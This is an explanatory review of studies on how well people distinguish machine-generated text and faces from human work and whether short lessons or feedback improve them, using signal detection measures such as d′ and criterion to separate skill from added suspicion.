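# Training people to tell machine-generated text and images from human ones, and what it suggests for overseeing stronger AI systems

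## What judges are asked to do, how their skill is measured, and how they do untrained

Many people cannot tell prose written by language models, or portraits made by image generators, from human work. Psychologists and computer scientists have been measuring how well people can do this since at least 2019, usually by showing volunteers a mixture of the two and asking which is which. Fewer experiments have tried to improve people's scores through training. The results are relevant to fraud and fake profiles. They are also relevant to checking AI systems' work, because an overseer, who judges whether a system's output is sound enough to accept, has the similar job of finding flawed items among plausible ones.

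Some of the hope that people can be trained to spot machine output comes from the old example of chick sexers, hatchery workers who sort day-old chicks into males and females. Popular accounts hold that they learn by guessing while an expert tells them "right" or "wrong", and that they become accurate without being able to say what they see. Experiments on spotting machine output give judges quite different tasks, so the scores need explaining before they can be compared.

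### Task formats and chance levels

In the most common task, the judge sees one item at a time and labels it "human" or "machine". With equal numbers of each, guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the pair format, the judge sees a human item and a machine item together and picks the machine one. Guessing also gives 50% here, but the task is easier, for reasons explained in the arithmetic below.

*Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 49 freelancers could find the one machine-written paragraph in each of 14 three-paragraph news articles. The machine-written paragraphs came from GPT-2 or GPT-3.5, two older language models from OpenAI. Guessing would give a score of 33%. When the freelancers worked alone, one half of the sample scored 46% and the other 49%.

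In a harder variant, judges have to find where a text switches from human to machine writing. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) tested this with an online game. Players read ten-sentence passages one sentence at a time. Each passage began with human writing, and in most of them a language model took over at some point and wrote the rest. Players stopped at the sentence they thought was the machine's first. They chose the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The exact sentence earned five points, with one point deducted for each sentence of delay, and stopping too early earned nothing. Players averaged 2.08 points a round, compared with 1.31 for guessing.

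Dugan and colleagues also report that, in passages with any machine text, players stopped somewhere inside the machine-written part 72.3% of the time. Lee and colleagues cite that number as the players' accuracy, which makes the game sound far easier than it was. But the low exact score is partly due to inattention and the scoring rule. In some rounds the passage switched to an unrelated news article, which should be obvious, and players still averaged only 2.75 points out of five. The players were also not quite untrained, because after every round the game showed them whether a human or a machine had written each sentence.

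### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The numbers of hits and false alarms describe a judge's performance on single items. A hit is a machine-generated item that the judge calls machine-generated, and a false alarm is a human-made item that the judge calls machine-generated. For an overseer, a hit is a flawed output called flawed, and a false alarm is a sound output called flawed.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, uses these two rates to separate a judge's skill from their tendency to answer "machine". *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) collects the formulas for the most popular tasks. The theory assumes that every item gives the judge some amount of evidence that a machine made it. The amount varies from item to item, and for a judge with any skill it is higher on average for machine items. Plotting the amounts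 for human and machine items gives two overlapping bell curves, which the basic version of the theory assumes are equally wide. Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the judge starts saying "machine".

Nobody can observe these quantities directly, but both follow from the two rates:

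d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If 20% of the curve lies to the left of a point, that point is 0.84 standard deviations below the middle, so z(0.20) is −0.84. Half the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. The same change in percentage points changes z more near 0% or 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.10. At exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite, so researchers adjust the count by half an answer in those cases, as in the mental imagery experiment *Mistaking imagination for reality*.

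A d′ of zero means the judge is guessing, and a negative d′ means the judge is systematically wrong. A judge with a positive c is reluctant to say "machine", and one with a negative c is inclined to say it.

Suppose a judge takes a lesson on spotting fakes. Before the lesson, the judge correctly identifies 40% of machine-generated items and mislabels 20% of human ones as machine-made. Afterwards, the figures are 60% and 40%.

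| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 40% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 40% |
| Accuracy, equal numbers of each kind | 60% | 60% |
| d′ | −0.253 + 0.842 = 0.59 | 0.253 + 0.253 = 0.51 |
| Criterion c | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy, one item in ten machine-made | 76% | 60% |

After the lesson, the judge catches 50% more fakes, but accuracy has not changed and sensitivity has fallen slightly. The lesson has shifted the judge's criterion, so the judge says "machine" more readily about everything, without having learned anything about fakes. Looking only at hits would therefore make the lesson seem successful. The bottom row depends on the base rate, the share of items that are machine-generated. Among a thousand items of which a hundred are fake, the judge catches 20 more fakes but makes 180 more false accusations. That could still be a worthwhile change of policy if missing a fake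 is very harmful.

The criterion matters much less with pairs, because the judge only has to pick whichever item looks more machine-made. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, chose pairs for a face-memory test on these grounds. For pairs the conversion is

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

The √2 appears because the judge compares two variable amounts of evidence, and the difference between them has √2 times the spread of either one. A judge with a d′ of 0.51 and a neutral criterion gets 60% on single items and 64% on pairs. A score of 60% on pairs therefore shows less skill than 60% on single items, with a d′ of only 0.36. Finding the odd item among three has no such short formula, but a numerical calculation puts the freelancers' scores of 46% to 49% at a d′ of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. They are about as skilled as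 the judge in the table, even though 47% looks much worse than 60%.

### Three kinds of training

In cue training, judges are told which signs to look for, with or without examples. The signs can be artifacts, meaning visible generation errors such as a misplaced tooth, or qualities of the whole image. Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) describes a lesson of the second kind, which pointed people to symmetry, proportion and attractiveness.

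With right-or-wrong feedback, the judge answers, learns whether the answer was correct, and moves on to the next item. In labelled practice, people study items already marked as human or machine-generated. Neither method includes an explanation of the signs that distinguish the two.

Cue training is possible only after someone has identified the signs to teach. Feedback and labelled practice can be given without knowing the signs, but someone has to know the right answer for every practice item. Experiments often combine these methods, which makes it hard to tell which one produced an improvement.

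All of these can shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. People given a list of flaws may start finding flaws in genuine photographs. Feedback lets judges notice that fakes are more common than they expected, and they can sensibly respond by saying "machine" more often, which by itself raises the hit rate. A training study that reports only hits therefore can't show whether sensitivity improved.

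### How untrained people do

*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the worst results on record. In the study, 110 people judged 96 faces, one at a time and without feedback. Half were photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection of portraits, and half were faces of fictional people that ChatGPT had made to match such photographs. The raw average accuracy was 43%. A statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and between faces estimated accuracy at 41%, with 62% of the real faces recognized as real and only 20% of the synthetic faces recognized as synthetic.

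The average d′ was −0.50 and the average criterion was 0.51. The judges leaned towards answering "real photo" overall, and they gave this answer more often to synthetic faces than to real ones, a pattern researchers call AI hyperrealism. They would have scored better by reversing every answer. The real photographs they misjudged tended to be the ones an earlier group of participants had misjudged, with a correlation of 0.66, so they were not answering at random.

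Three more experiments by Kramer and colleagues used celebrities. Accuracy was 52% when participants saw a single image, and 58% when a new group also saw two genuine, labelled photographs of the same celebrity beside it. With the photographs, d′ was also higher (0.46 instead of 0.10) and the criterion was lower (0.10 instead of 0.49). In the last experiment, participants saw three unlabelled images and had to say which one was synthetic, or that none was. They scored 41%, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, although the same score was a failure in the test with fictional faces.

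Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found nearly the opposite of what Kramer and colleagues did, using similar materials. From August 2025 to January 2026, 1,664 people judged 20 portraits each. The real portraits came from the same Flickr collection, and the synthetic ones from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85.2%. People on phones detected 80% of the ChatGPT portraits, compared with 20% for participants in the Kramer study.

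Several differences could explain the gap. Kim and Kim recruited volunteers through social media for what was in effect a game, and gave them four practice trials with feedback. Kramer and colleagues paid their participants and gave no feedback. They also adjusted every synthetic face by hand, changing its brightness, contrast, saturation, colour temperature and blur until it resembled the matching photograph. Nobody seems to have compared the two procedures directly, but the adjustment looks like a strong candidate. Among Kim and Kim's phone users, those who said they relied on texture scored 4.0 points higher than others, and those who said they relied on a painting-like look scored 2.4 points higher. Matching the blur and colour of a photograph would probably weaken those signs.

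Baseline accuracy varied even within that study. Imagen 3 portraits were easier to judge than ChatGPT's, with 88% accuracy on phones. Accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points with each year of age on phones and by 0.2 on computers.

In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed the largest recent collection of judgements, which covers more than faces. It contains about 287,000 answers from 12,500 players of an online quiz during one week in August 2024. The players were right 62% of the time, but about two-thirds of the images they saw were AI-generated, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have scored around 67%. Sensitivity is therefore a fairer measure than accuracy. The players correctly identified 63% of the AI images and, by subtraction, about 60% of the real ones. This gives a pooled d′ of a little under 0.6,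 which is better than guessing and close to where the judge in the worked example began.

Players did best on images of people and worst on natural and urban landscapes. The three images that fewer than 20% of players judged correctly were all genuine photographs, including one of American troops in Afghanistan in which the lighting and the frozen rotor blades looked unnatural. Accuracy fell below 50% on two kinds of fake: faces made by generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, and real photographs in which software had replaced one element. Roca and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the generators, because they did not balance the difficulty of the images across generators.

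How researchers choose their images probably affects judges' accuracy as much as which generator they use. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), Pavão ran each prompt through Midjourney several times and kept the most realistic results. His 165 users scored 54%, and accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%. He notes that people who post AI portraits online also pick their best attempts. Kellogg Insight's *When Put to the Test, Are We Any Good at Spotting AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged about five images in six correctly, and did better the longer they looked. Sulimani and colleagues showed only the inner features of faces, in greyscale, and still found 65% accuracy on real and synthetic faces alike, with almost no bias toward either answer (a criterion of almost exactly zero). Because untrained scores vary this much, a trained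 group's score means little without an untrained group that judged the same images.

Repetition alone seems to barely improve judges' scores. Pavão's users averaged 53.3% in their first session and 53.8% over all sessions. *TURING* (2026), an experiment with people judging AI-written text, found a learning effect of 0.1 to 0.2%.

Confidence is an inconsistent guide to who is good at the task. In Kim and Kim's phone sample, people who rated themselves better at detection tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.41), but Sulimani and colleagues found no significant relation among 54 participants. Both studies asked for a single overall rating after the test, so neither shows whether judges know which of their individual answers to trust.

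Results also differ by medium. CISPA's *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2025) surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China and found accuracy below 50% for images and slightly higher for text and audio. The University of Florida (2026) reported that people performed at chance on still deepfake faces, while detection programs reached 97%, but that people beat the programs on video.

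*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 and found average accuracies from 28% to 100%. The extremes came from small samples: 20 language instructors judging translations, and two poetry critics. Only eight of 34 estimates were clearly above 50%, including all three for voices, three of seven for images, and two of 24 for text. The count for text is probably too low, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of raters, regardless of how many items each one judged. Small panels could therefore hardly ever show accuracy clearly above chance. For example, two raters who identified AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy were not counted as beating chance.

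Still, most of the text results are near 50%, and studies with larger samples have found similar results. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish news text by six language models from human writing. Expectations can also matter a good deal. In an experiment by Kober and colleagues that Ramos includes, people who knew that their chat partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who weren't warned, though only 21 women took part.

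Longer excerpts make machine-generated text easier to identify, or at least did with older models. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019) describes a test in which raters first saw 16 word-fragments and then increasingly long excerpts. Expert raters were more than 70% accurate on the longest excerpts. Crowd workers did poorly, and more than 70% of their "definitely" answers were "definitely human", although half of the texts came from a machine.

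*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) is the usual reference for the years before these studies. This meta-analysis pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.9% to 62.1%. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, and all four confidence intervals included 50%. The literature search ended in October 2024, so the figures don't cover newer generators. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces and found an average of 56.1%. Stockner and colleagues conclude that people beat chance, while Diel and colleagues concluded that they do not. The two averages are nearly the same, and the conclusions differ because the averages were estimated with different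 precision.

Both meta-analyses also pooled experiments that tried to improve people's accuracy. Accuracy in these experiments was 65.1% in the analysis by Diel and colleagues and 62.2% in the one by Stockner and colleagues. The higher figure combines feedback training with AI assistance and software that exaggerates a fake's distortions, so it can't be used to measure how much people learn.

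## Experiments that teach people which signs to look for

Many training experiments use cue training, probably because it is cheap and a lesson can fit on one page.

### Short lessons for judges of text

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, first tested 780 untrained judges from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each judge read five passages of a little over 100 words and rated them on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The passages were stories, local news articles or recipes. The machine-written ones came from either GPT-2 or its much larger successor GPT-3, which was then new.

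Judges distinguished GPT-2 text from human text correctly 57.9% of the time. With GPT-3, their accuracy was 49.9%, no better than guessing. It fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%.

The researchers also asked judges to explain their answers, and sorted 150 of the explanations from the GPT-3 group. Comments on form, such as grammar, spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments on content. Many explanations contradicted each other. Some judges took correct grammar as a sign of a human writer, because they thought machines wrote badly. Another took a missing Oxford comma as a sign of one, because "a computer would know better". Others relied on beliefs about what machines could not do. One judge called a text human "because it talked about love which robots know nothing about". Another thought a machine could not understand a pirate who wanted to be home with his wife and son,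 but GPT-3 had written the story about him. Judges who read the same passage agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

Clark and colleagues then recruited 1,170 new judges for the GPT-3 passages and gave each of them one of three short lessons:

- **Instructions.** Judges read that they should look for repetition and factual errors, and that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
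- **Examples.** Judges practised on three passages. After each guess they saw the right answer and a short explanation of what gave the passage away.
- **Pairs.** Judges saw the same three passages, each beside one from the opposite source with the same opening. They picked the machine-written one and then read the same explanations.

The examples and pairs therefore combined cue training with a little right-or-wrong feedback.

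Accuracy was 52% after the instructions, 55% after the examples and 53% after the pairs. Only the examples improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and only with all three kinds of text combined. The examples raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, but none of these gains was significant by itself. The researchers suggest that accuracy rose most for stories because the examples corrected the belief that machines can't write creatively.

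False-alarm rates can be calculated from the published figures, assuming equal numbers of human and machine passages. Untrained judges had a hit rate of 36% and a false-alarm rate of 35%. Training with examples raised these to 50% and 39%, and training with pairs raised them to 50% and 45%. Both kinds of training made judges more willing to answer "machine", but that willingness explains most of the extra hits after training with pairs.

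The examples raised judges' confidence more than their accuracy. The share of "definitely" answers rose from about 50% to 65%, while accuracy rose by five points. Judges also paid more attention to content, and the share of comments about it doubled to 50% in a second sample of 150 explanations. Content is a sensible thing to check when a model's grammar is good, but judges still disagreed with each other nearly as much as before.

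The untrained judges came from the earlier experiment, so people weren't randomly assigned to a lesson or to no lesson, which weakens the comparison. The lessons were also very short, and Clark and colleagues thought longer training might work better. They had tried a more demanding lesson, in which people rewrote machine text to make it sound human, but fewer than 30% of recruits stayed with it. GPT-3 is now six years old, so the scores mean little for current models.

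### Lists of artifacts for faces

Amy Dawel, who led the Australian National University work on symmetry and proportion, doubts that images are better suited to this kind of teaching, even though a teacher can point at flaws in an image. She said in July 2026 that training on artifacts "has had limited success", partly because generators have improved and partly because fraudsters can avoid pictures with obvious flaws.

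Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, tested artifact lists under fairly favorable conditions. They took their synthetic faces from StyleGAN2, a popular generator of the older adversarial type, and did not remove the ones with visible errors. They randomly assigned 280 people to four groups, and each person judged 20 faces from a pool of 50 synthetic and 50 real ones.

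The control group ranked greeting messages as a filler task. Another group looked at 20 synthetic faces, labelled as such, without explanation. The remaining two groups studied ten telltale signs, including mismatched earrings, strange clothing fabric and colours that bleed in from the background. Each sign came with a short description and two example pictures. One of these groups also saw the names of the signs below every test image as a reminder.

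Average accuracy was 59.7% in the control group, 60.5% after the labelled faces, 64.2% after the ten signs and 64.3% with reminders. These differences were not statistically significant. The separate scores for real and synthetic faces changed much more. People with reminders recognized 69% of the synthetic faces, compared with 52% in the control group, but only 60% of the real faces, compared with 68%.

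The list may still have helped, since the experiment was large enough to detect a moderate effect but not a small one. Based on the spread of scores in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the ten signs without reminders runs from about zero to nine points.

Some signs were also more reliable than others. When people called a face synthetic, they most often cited accessories that made no sense, but when they did, they were wrong almost as often as they were right. They cited strange fabric and mismatched earrings less often, but usually correctly. A shorter list of signs might have worked better, though Bray and colleagues did not test one. Participants' confidence was high in every group and unrelated to their accuracy.

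A lesson could also show people how fakes relate to real photographs and let them work out the signs themselves. *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (Chen, Seo and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with a lesson on artifacts. The 237 participants judged 32 faces before a lesson, another 32 after it, and a final 32 after a second lesson of the same type. Half of the faces in each round were real.

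The artifact group learned three signs: odd accessories, blobs or strange skin texture, and faulty backgrounds or outlines. The generation group pressed one button to see three real faces and another to see a synthetic face. The software picked the real faces at random from those of the same gender or race, though the exercise presented the synthetic face as based on them. This group was therefore mostly looking at labelled real and synthetic faces. The remaining participants had both lessons.

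Across all groups, accuracy on synthetic faces rose from 52% to 71% after one lesson and was 70% after two. Accuracy on real faces fell from 64% to 59% and then to 57%. Overall accuracy rose from 58% to 65%, then fell to 63%, so the second lesson did not help. The type of lesson made no significant difference to detection of synthetic faces overall. Afterwards, 54% of people in the generation group named at least one sign from the artifact lesson, although nobody had told them about those signs.

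Chen and colleagues had no untrained group, so practice may have contributed to the improvement, though probably not much, since Pavão's users gained only half a point from repetition. The lessons also appear to have helped with faces that had few visible flaws. All the lesson images came from StyleGAN3, but half of the synthetic test faces were StyleGAN2 images that other researchers had selected for having no obvious artifacts. The published averages imply that participants at first called about 36% of these StyleGAN2 faces synthetic, the same rate as for real faces. After one lesson, they called 59% of the StyleGAN2 faces and 41% of the real faces synthetic.

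Participants reported about 80% confidence in their judgements of real faces in all three rounds, even though their accuracy on those faces dropped by seven points.

### Written hints, pictures and games

These experiments differ in their images as well as their lessons, so it is hard to know what form a lesson should take. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five lesson formats on the same images. After exclusions, the study had 1,112 participants, divided about equally among the five lessons and a control group that received none. Everyone then judged ten AI-generated images and five real ones. The images included portraits, everyday scenes and invented news events.

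One group read five written hints, which described anatomical errors (such as merged fingers), an overly perfect style, objects that could not work, violations of physics (such as wrong shadows), and culturally implausible scenes. A second group read the same hints with a picture illustrating each one, such as the well-known fake of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket for the implausible scenes. A third group played a game with the same pictures and hints, earning points for clicking on each error within 30 seconds. The other two groups had no hints. One judged ten practice images with right-or-wrong feedback, and the other read a paragraph on how image generators work.

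The control group recognized 61.3% of the fakes. The illustrated hints raised this by 13 percentage points and the written hints by 7.5. The game, the feedback and the paragraph on generators made no significant difference. Ten practice images may be too few for feedback to work, so this is weak evidence against feedback in general. It is less surprising that the paragraph didn't help, since it explained how generators learn from pictures but didn't mention any signs to look for.

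The results for real images are less clear than Geissler and colleagues suggest when they conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical. People who had seen the illustrated hints recognized 80% of the real images, compared with 84% in the control group, and the data are compatible with anything from one percentage point better to nine worse. The researchers tested whether each difference was reliably smaller than five points, and every test was inconclusive. The estimates are imprecise partly because each person judged only five real images.

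The researchers then repeated the experiment with 561 new participants, this time registering their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The control group recognized 68% of the fakes. Illustrated hints raised this to 81% and written hints to 80%, so the pictures added very little this time. The game also seemed to help, with 78%, but its players recognized only 75% of the real images, against 83% in the control group, a statistically significant drop. Participants given illustrated hints still recognized 83% of the real images.

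Both experiments included a second test two weeks later, with images the participants had not seen. In the main experiment, the advantage of the illustrated hints had shrunk from 13 points to about five and was no longer significant. In the repeat experiment, it was still nearly nine points and significant. None of the other lessons had a significant effect after two weeks in either experiment.

### A half-hour lesson for intelligence analysts

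In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave a longer lesson to 32 US government intelligence analysts, who may have to judge images at work. An expert taught them remotely for 30 minutes, using slides with 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones.

The lesson covered the same five categories of error as Geissler's hints. The expert encouraged analysts to look both for evidence of AI and for anything that AI tends to be unable to produce. The real images had flaws such as compression marks and uneven focus, to teach analysts that an oddity does not prove an image is fake. The expert also warned them not to rely on any single sign.

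Each analyst judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 afterwards. The AI images came from diffusion models, the kind of generator behind text-to-image systems such as Midjourney. They ranged from portraits to candid group scenes, and nearly all had a real counterpart with a similar subject. The researchers divided the images into two sets, A and B. One group of analysts judged set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other group did the reverse. This counterbalancing prevents an easier second set from being mistaken for learning.

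Analysts started at about 72% accuracy, close to what members of the public had scored on a larger pool of the same images. Kamali and colleagues report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). They attribute this mainly to real images, on which they report a rise of 14.2 points, though with only 32 people the interval is very wide, from 0.7 to 27.7. The estimated 4-point rise on AI images was not significant.

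A large gain on real images would set this lesson apart from the others. But the figures of 9 and 14.2 points are differences between the improvements of two groups that had both taken the lesson, so they do not measure its effect.

Suppose the lesson adds L points to an analyst's accuracy, and set A is E points easier than set B. Analysts who go from set B to set A improve by L + E, and those who go from A to B improve by L − E. The difference between the two improvements is 2E, which depends only on the difficulty of the images, and their average is L. In the published estimates, one group improved by 10 points and the other by 1, which gives a difference of 9 points and an average of 5.5.

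The same correction changes where the analysts appear to have improved. The figures below come from rounded estimates, so the gains could be off by about a point.

| | Set A, before → after | Set B, before → after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 72% → 78% | 68% → 73% | 5.5 points |
| Real images | 67% → 71% | 61% → 63% | 3 points |
| AI images | 78% → 87% | 77% → 84% | 8 points |

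The portrait results confirm that something is wrong with the original calculation. Kamali and colleagues report a gain of 39.8 points on portraits, but analysts scored 69.3% on them before the lesson, so a gain of that size would take them to 109%.

There is still good evidence that the analysts learned something. The researchers also ran a signal detection analysis that averaged over both groups, which cancels out the difference between the image sets. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.003). The criterion moved slightly towards answering "AI", but not significantly. The analysts also gave more specific reasons after the lesson, such as one analyst's observation that "chair seats don't levitate, usually". Analysts with no experience of digital forensics improved by 9.2 points and those with more than a year of it by 2.0, though each of these groups had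 only about ten people.

The experiment had no group that judged both sets without a lesson, and it didn't test people again later. Kamali and colleagues suggest that their 50 examples may have taught people more than the five in Geissler's illustrated hints, but the corrected figures leave little advantage to explain. They also contrast their lesson with Bray's, which they describe as a checklist without examples, although Bray's participants saw two pictures for every sign.

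### Added suspicion that passes for skill

A lesson on flaws may make people more suspicious without making them better at telling fakes from real ones. To help separate the two effects, the "Suspicion alone" column in the table below shows an estimate of how many fakes the untrained group would have caught if it had made as many false alarms as the trained group. The estimate assumes that sensitivity stays at the untrained level.

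| Lesson | Hits, without → with | False alarms, without → with | Suspicion alone | d′, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, examples | 36% → 50% | 35% → 39% | 40% | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Clark, pairs | 36% → 50% | 35% → 45% | 46% | 0.02 → 0.13 |
| Bray, labelled fakes only | 52% → 62% | 32% → 40% | 61% | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| Bray, ten signs | 52% → 62% | 32% → 34% | 55% | 0.52 → 0.72 |
| Bray, ten signs with reminders | 52% → 69% | 32% → 40% | 60% | 0.52 → 0.76 |
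| Chen, all groups after one lesson | 52% → 71% | 36% → 41% | 57% | 0.41 → 0.79 |
| Geissler, illustrated hints | 61% → 74% | 16% → 20% | 67% | 1.28 → 1.49 |
| Geissler, illustrated hints (repeat) | 68% → 81% | 17% → 17% | 69% | 1.45 → 1.84 |
| Geissler, game (repeat) | 68% → 78% | 17% → 25% | 78% | 1.45 → 1.43 |
| Kamali, half-hour lesson | 78% → 86% | 36% → 33% | 75% | 1.11 → 1.50 |

These values come from group averages, so they are approximate, and the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Looking at 20 labelled fakes raised hits by ten points in Bray's experiment, and so did the game in Geissler's repeat, but suspicion alone would have produced nearly the same increases. Suspicion also accounts for about two-thirds of the extra hits after Clark's pairs.

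With Bray's lists of signs, Chen's lessons and the illustrated hints in Geissler's main experiment, greater suspicion explains between a quarter and a half of the extra hits, but people also seem to have become somewhat more discerning. False alarms did not rise in Kamali's experiment or in Geissler's repeat of the illustrated hints. Kamali and colleagues cite two further experiments in which training on artifacts improved detection of synthetic faces but reduced accuracy on real ones. One of these involved super-recognizers, who score far above average on tests of recognizing and matching faces.

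About two-thirds of Geissler's test images were fake, as in the quiz by Roca and colleagues, so overall accuracy is misleading. In the repeat, the overall score would have been 73% in the control group and 77% after the game, even though the players were no better at telling real images from fake ones. Scoring the real images separately makes this obvious.

False alarms also matter where fakes are rare. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 profile pictures on a website are synthetic. At the rates in Bray's experiment, people given the ten signs and reminders would catch about nine more of the fakes than the control group, but they would also mistake about 75 more real pictures for synthetic ones.

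Some added suspicion can be reasonable, however, because judges may start out labeling too few items as machine-made. Bray's control group called only 8.4 of their 20 faces synthetic, when about ten were on average, and Clark's untrained judges answered "human" about two-thirds of the time. But telling judges in one sentence what share of the items is machine-made might correct this as well as a lesson does.

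Chen and colleagues think people become too suspicious when the lesson lacks real images. Their artifact group saw only synthetic faces during training, and its accuracy on real faces fell from 59% after the first lesson to 54% after the second. The group that had both lessons, and so also saw real faces, stayed at about 61%. The gap was larger among people who had started with above-average scores, whose accuracy on real faces fell from 76% to 54% in the artifact group but only from 79% to 70% in the group that had both lessons. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because people chosen for a high score tend to do worse on the next test, but this applies to both groups.

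The other experiments give mixed evidence on whether including real images in a lesson prevents false alarms. Bray's participants saw only fakes during their lessons, and their false alarms rose even when nobody had told them what to look for. Kamali's lesson included a few real images with misleading flaws, and false alarms did not rise. But Geissler's illustrated hints contained no real images, and they did no harm in the repeat experiment. None of these experiments taught two groups the same signs with the same fakes and varied only whether they also saw real images.

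## Face experiments that combine a lesson with practice

People who practise on a mixture of real and synthetic faces, with feedback after each answer, find out when they have mistaken a real face for a synthetic one. They can't learn this from a lesson that shows only flawed fakes, so some researchers have tested combining a lesson on artifacts with practice and feedback.

### Feedback after every face

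Nightingale and Farid (2022) ran an early and much-cited experiment of this kind, reported in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*. They matched each of 400 faces made by StyleGAN2 to a real portrait of someone of similar age, race, gender and general appearance. In the first part, 315 paid participants each judged 128 faces, half of them real, and were right 48.2% of the time.

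*Synthetic faces* (Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), an early summary of the experiment, reports that this group saw a brief tutorial with examples of real and synthetic faces, although later papers call the group untrained. The examples evidently helped little, since the group's d′ was −0.09, with no bias towards either answer.

A second group of 219 people took a short lesson on specific artifacts, then judged faces as the first group had, but learned after each answer whether it was correct. They scored 59.0%, almost eleven points more than the first group. A change of criterion can't explain the gain, because people with a d′ just below zero score no more than 50% wherever they set their criterion. If the second group was also unbiased, its d′ was about 0.46.

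Chen and colleagues, who modelled their artifact lesson on this one, report that accuracy stayed level over the session, and they conclude that the feedback had a limited effect. That is a reasonable reading, but people may instead have learned all they could from the first few answers, for instance by finding out which artifacts to trust. Tiredness could also have offset some later learning.

Even with the lesson and constant feedback, people got about two faces in five wrong. Some faces were much easier to judge than others, and Nightingale said in Scientific American's *Humans Find AI-Generated Faces More Trustworthy Than the Real Thing* that participants overwhelmingly identified some of the fakes.

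Eye position may have been useless for telling real faces from generated ones in the experiment. Farid points out in *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* that StyleGAN always puts the eyes in the same position, which could help people looking through profile pictures on a social network. But the experiment's real faces came from the Flickr collection, whose portraits are aligned the same way. The other signs he lists, such as mismatched earrings and impossible structures in the background, would still have worked.

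### Five minutes of training before the test

In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave participants feedback only before the test, so the test scores reflect what people had already learned. They tested 664 people, including 283 super-recognizers, who had scored at least two standard deviations above the mean on three or more tests of face memory and matching. The other 381 had typical ability or came from the general public.

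The test contained 80 faces made by StyleGAN3 and 80 real ones from the Flickr collection. The researchers left out images with hats, glasses or a hand over the face, which removed some of the accessories that appear on lists of features to check for artifacts.

The training took about five minutes and had three steps:

1. Participants saw six synthetic faces, one at a time, with a sentence about what was wrong with each. One had a "middle tooth", and another had hair that looked odd where it met the face.
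2. They judged ten practice faces and learned after each answer whether it was correct.
3. They looked at the six flawed faces again.

They then took the test without feedback and had up to ten seconds for each face. Other participants took the same test without training. Another set of participants, also split into trained and untrained groups, saw a real and a synthetic face side by side and had to pick the synthetic one.

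The table shows results for super-recognizers and for typical judges from Prolific, a website where people do paid studies. The false-alarm rates come from Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*.

| | Typical judges, untrained → trained | Super-recognizers, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Single faces: hits | 31% → 51% | 41% → 64% |
| Single faces: false alarms | 46% → 49% | 39% → 37% |
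| Single faces: d′ | −0.49 → 0.07 | 0.02 → 0.74 |
| Single faces: criterion | 0.34 → 0.00 | 0.32 → −0.02 |
| Single faces: time per answer | 1.6 s → 3.0 s | 2.2 s → 4.3 s |
| Pairs: accuracy | 42% → 48% | 54% → 64% |
| Pairs: d′ | −0.32 → −0.09 | 0.18 → 0.58 |
| Pairs: time per answer | 2.2 s → 4.1 s | 3.6 s → 4.9 s |

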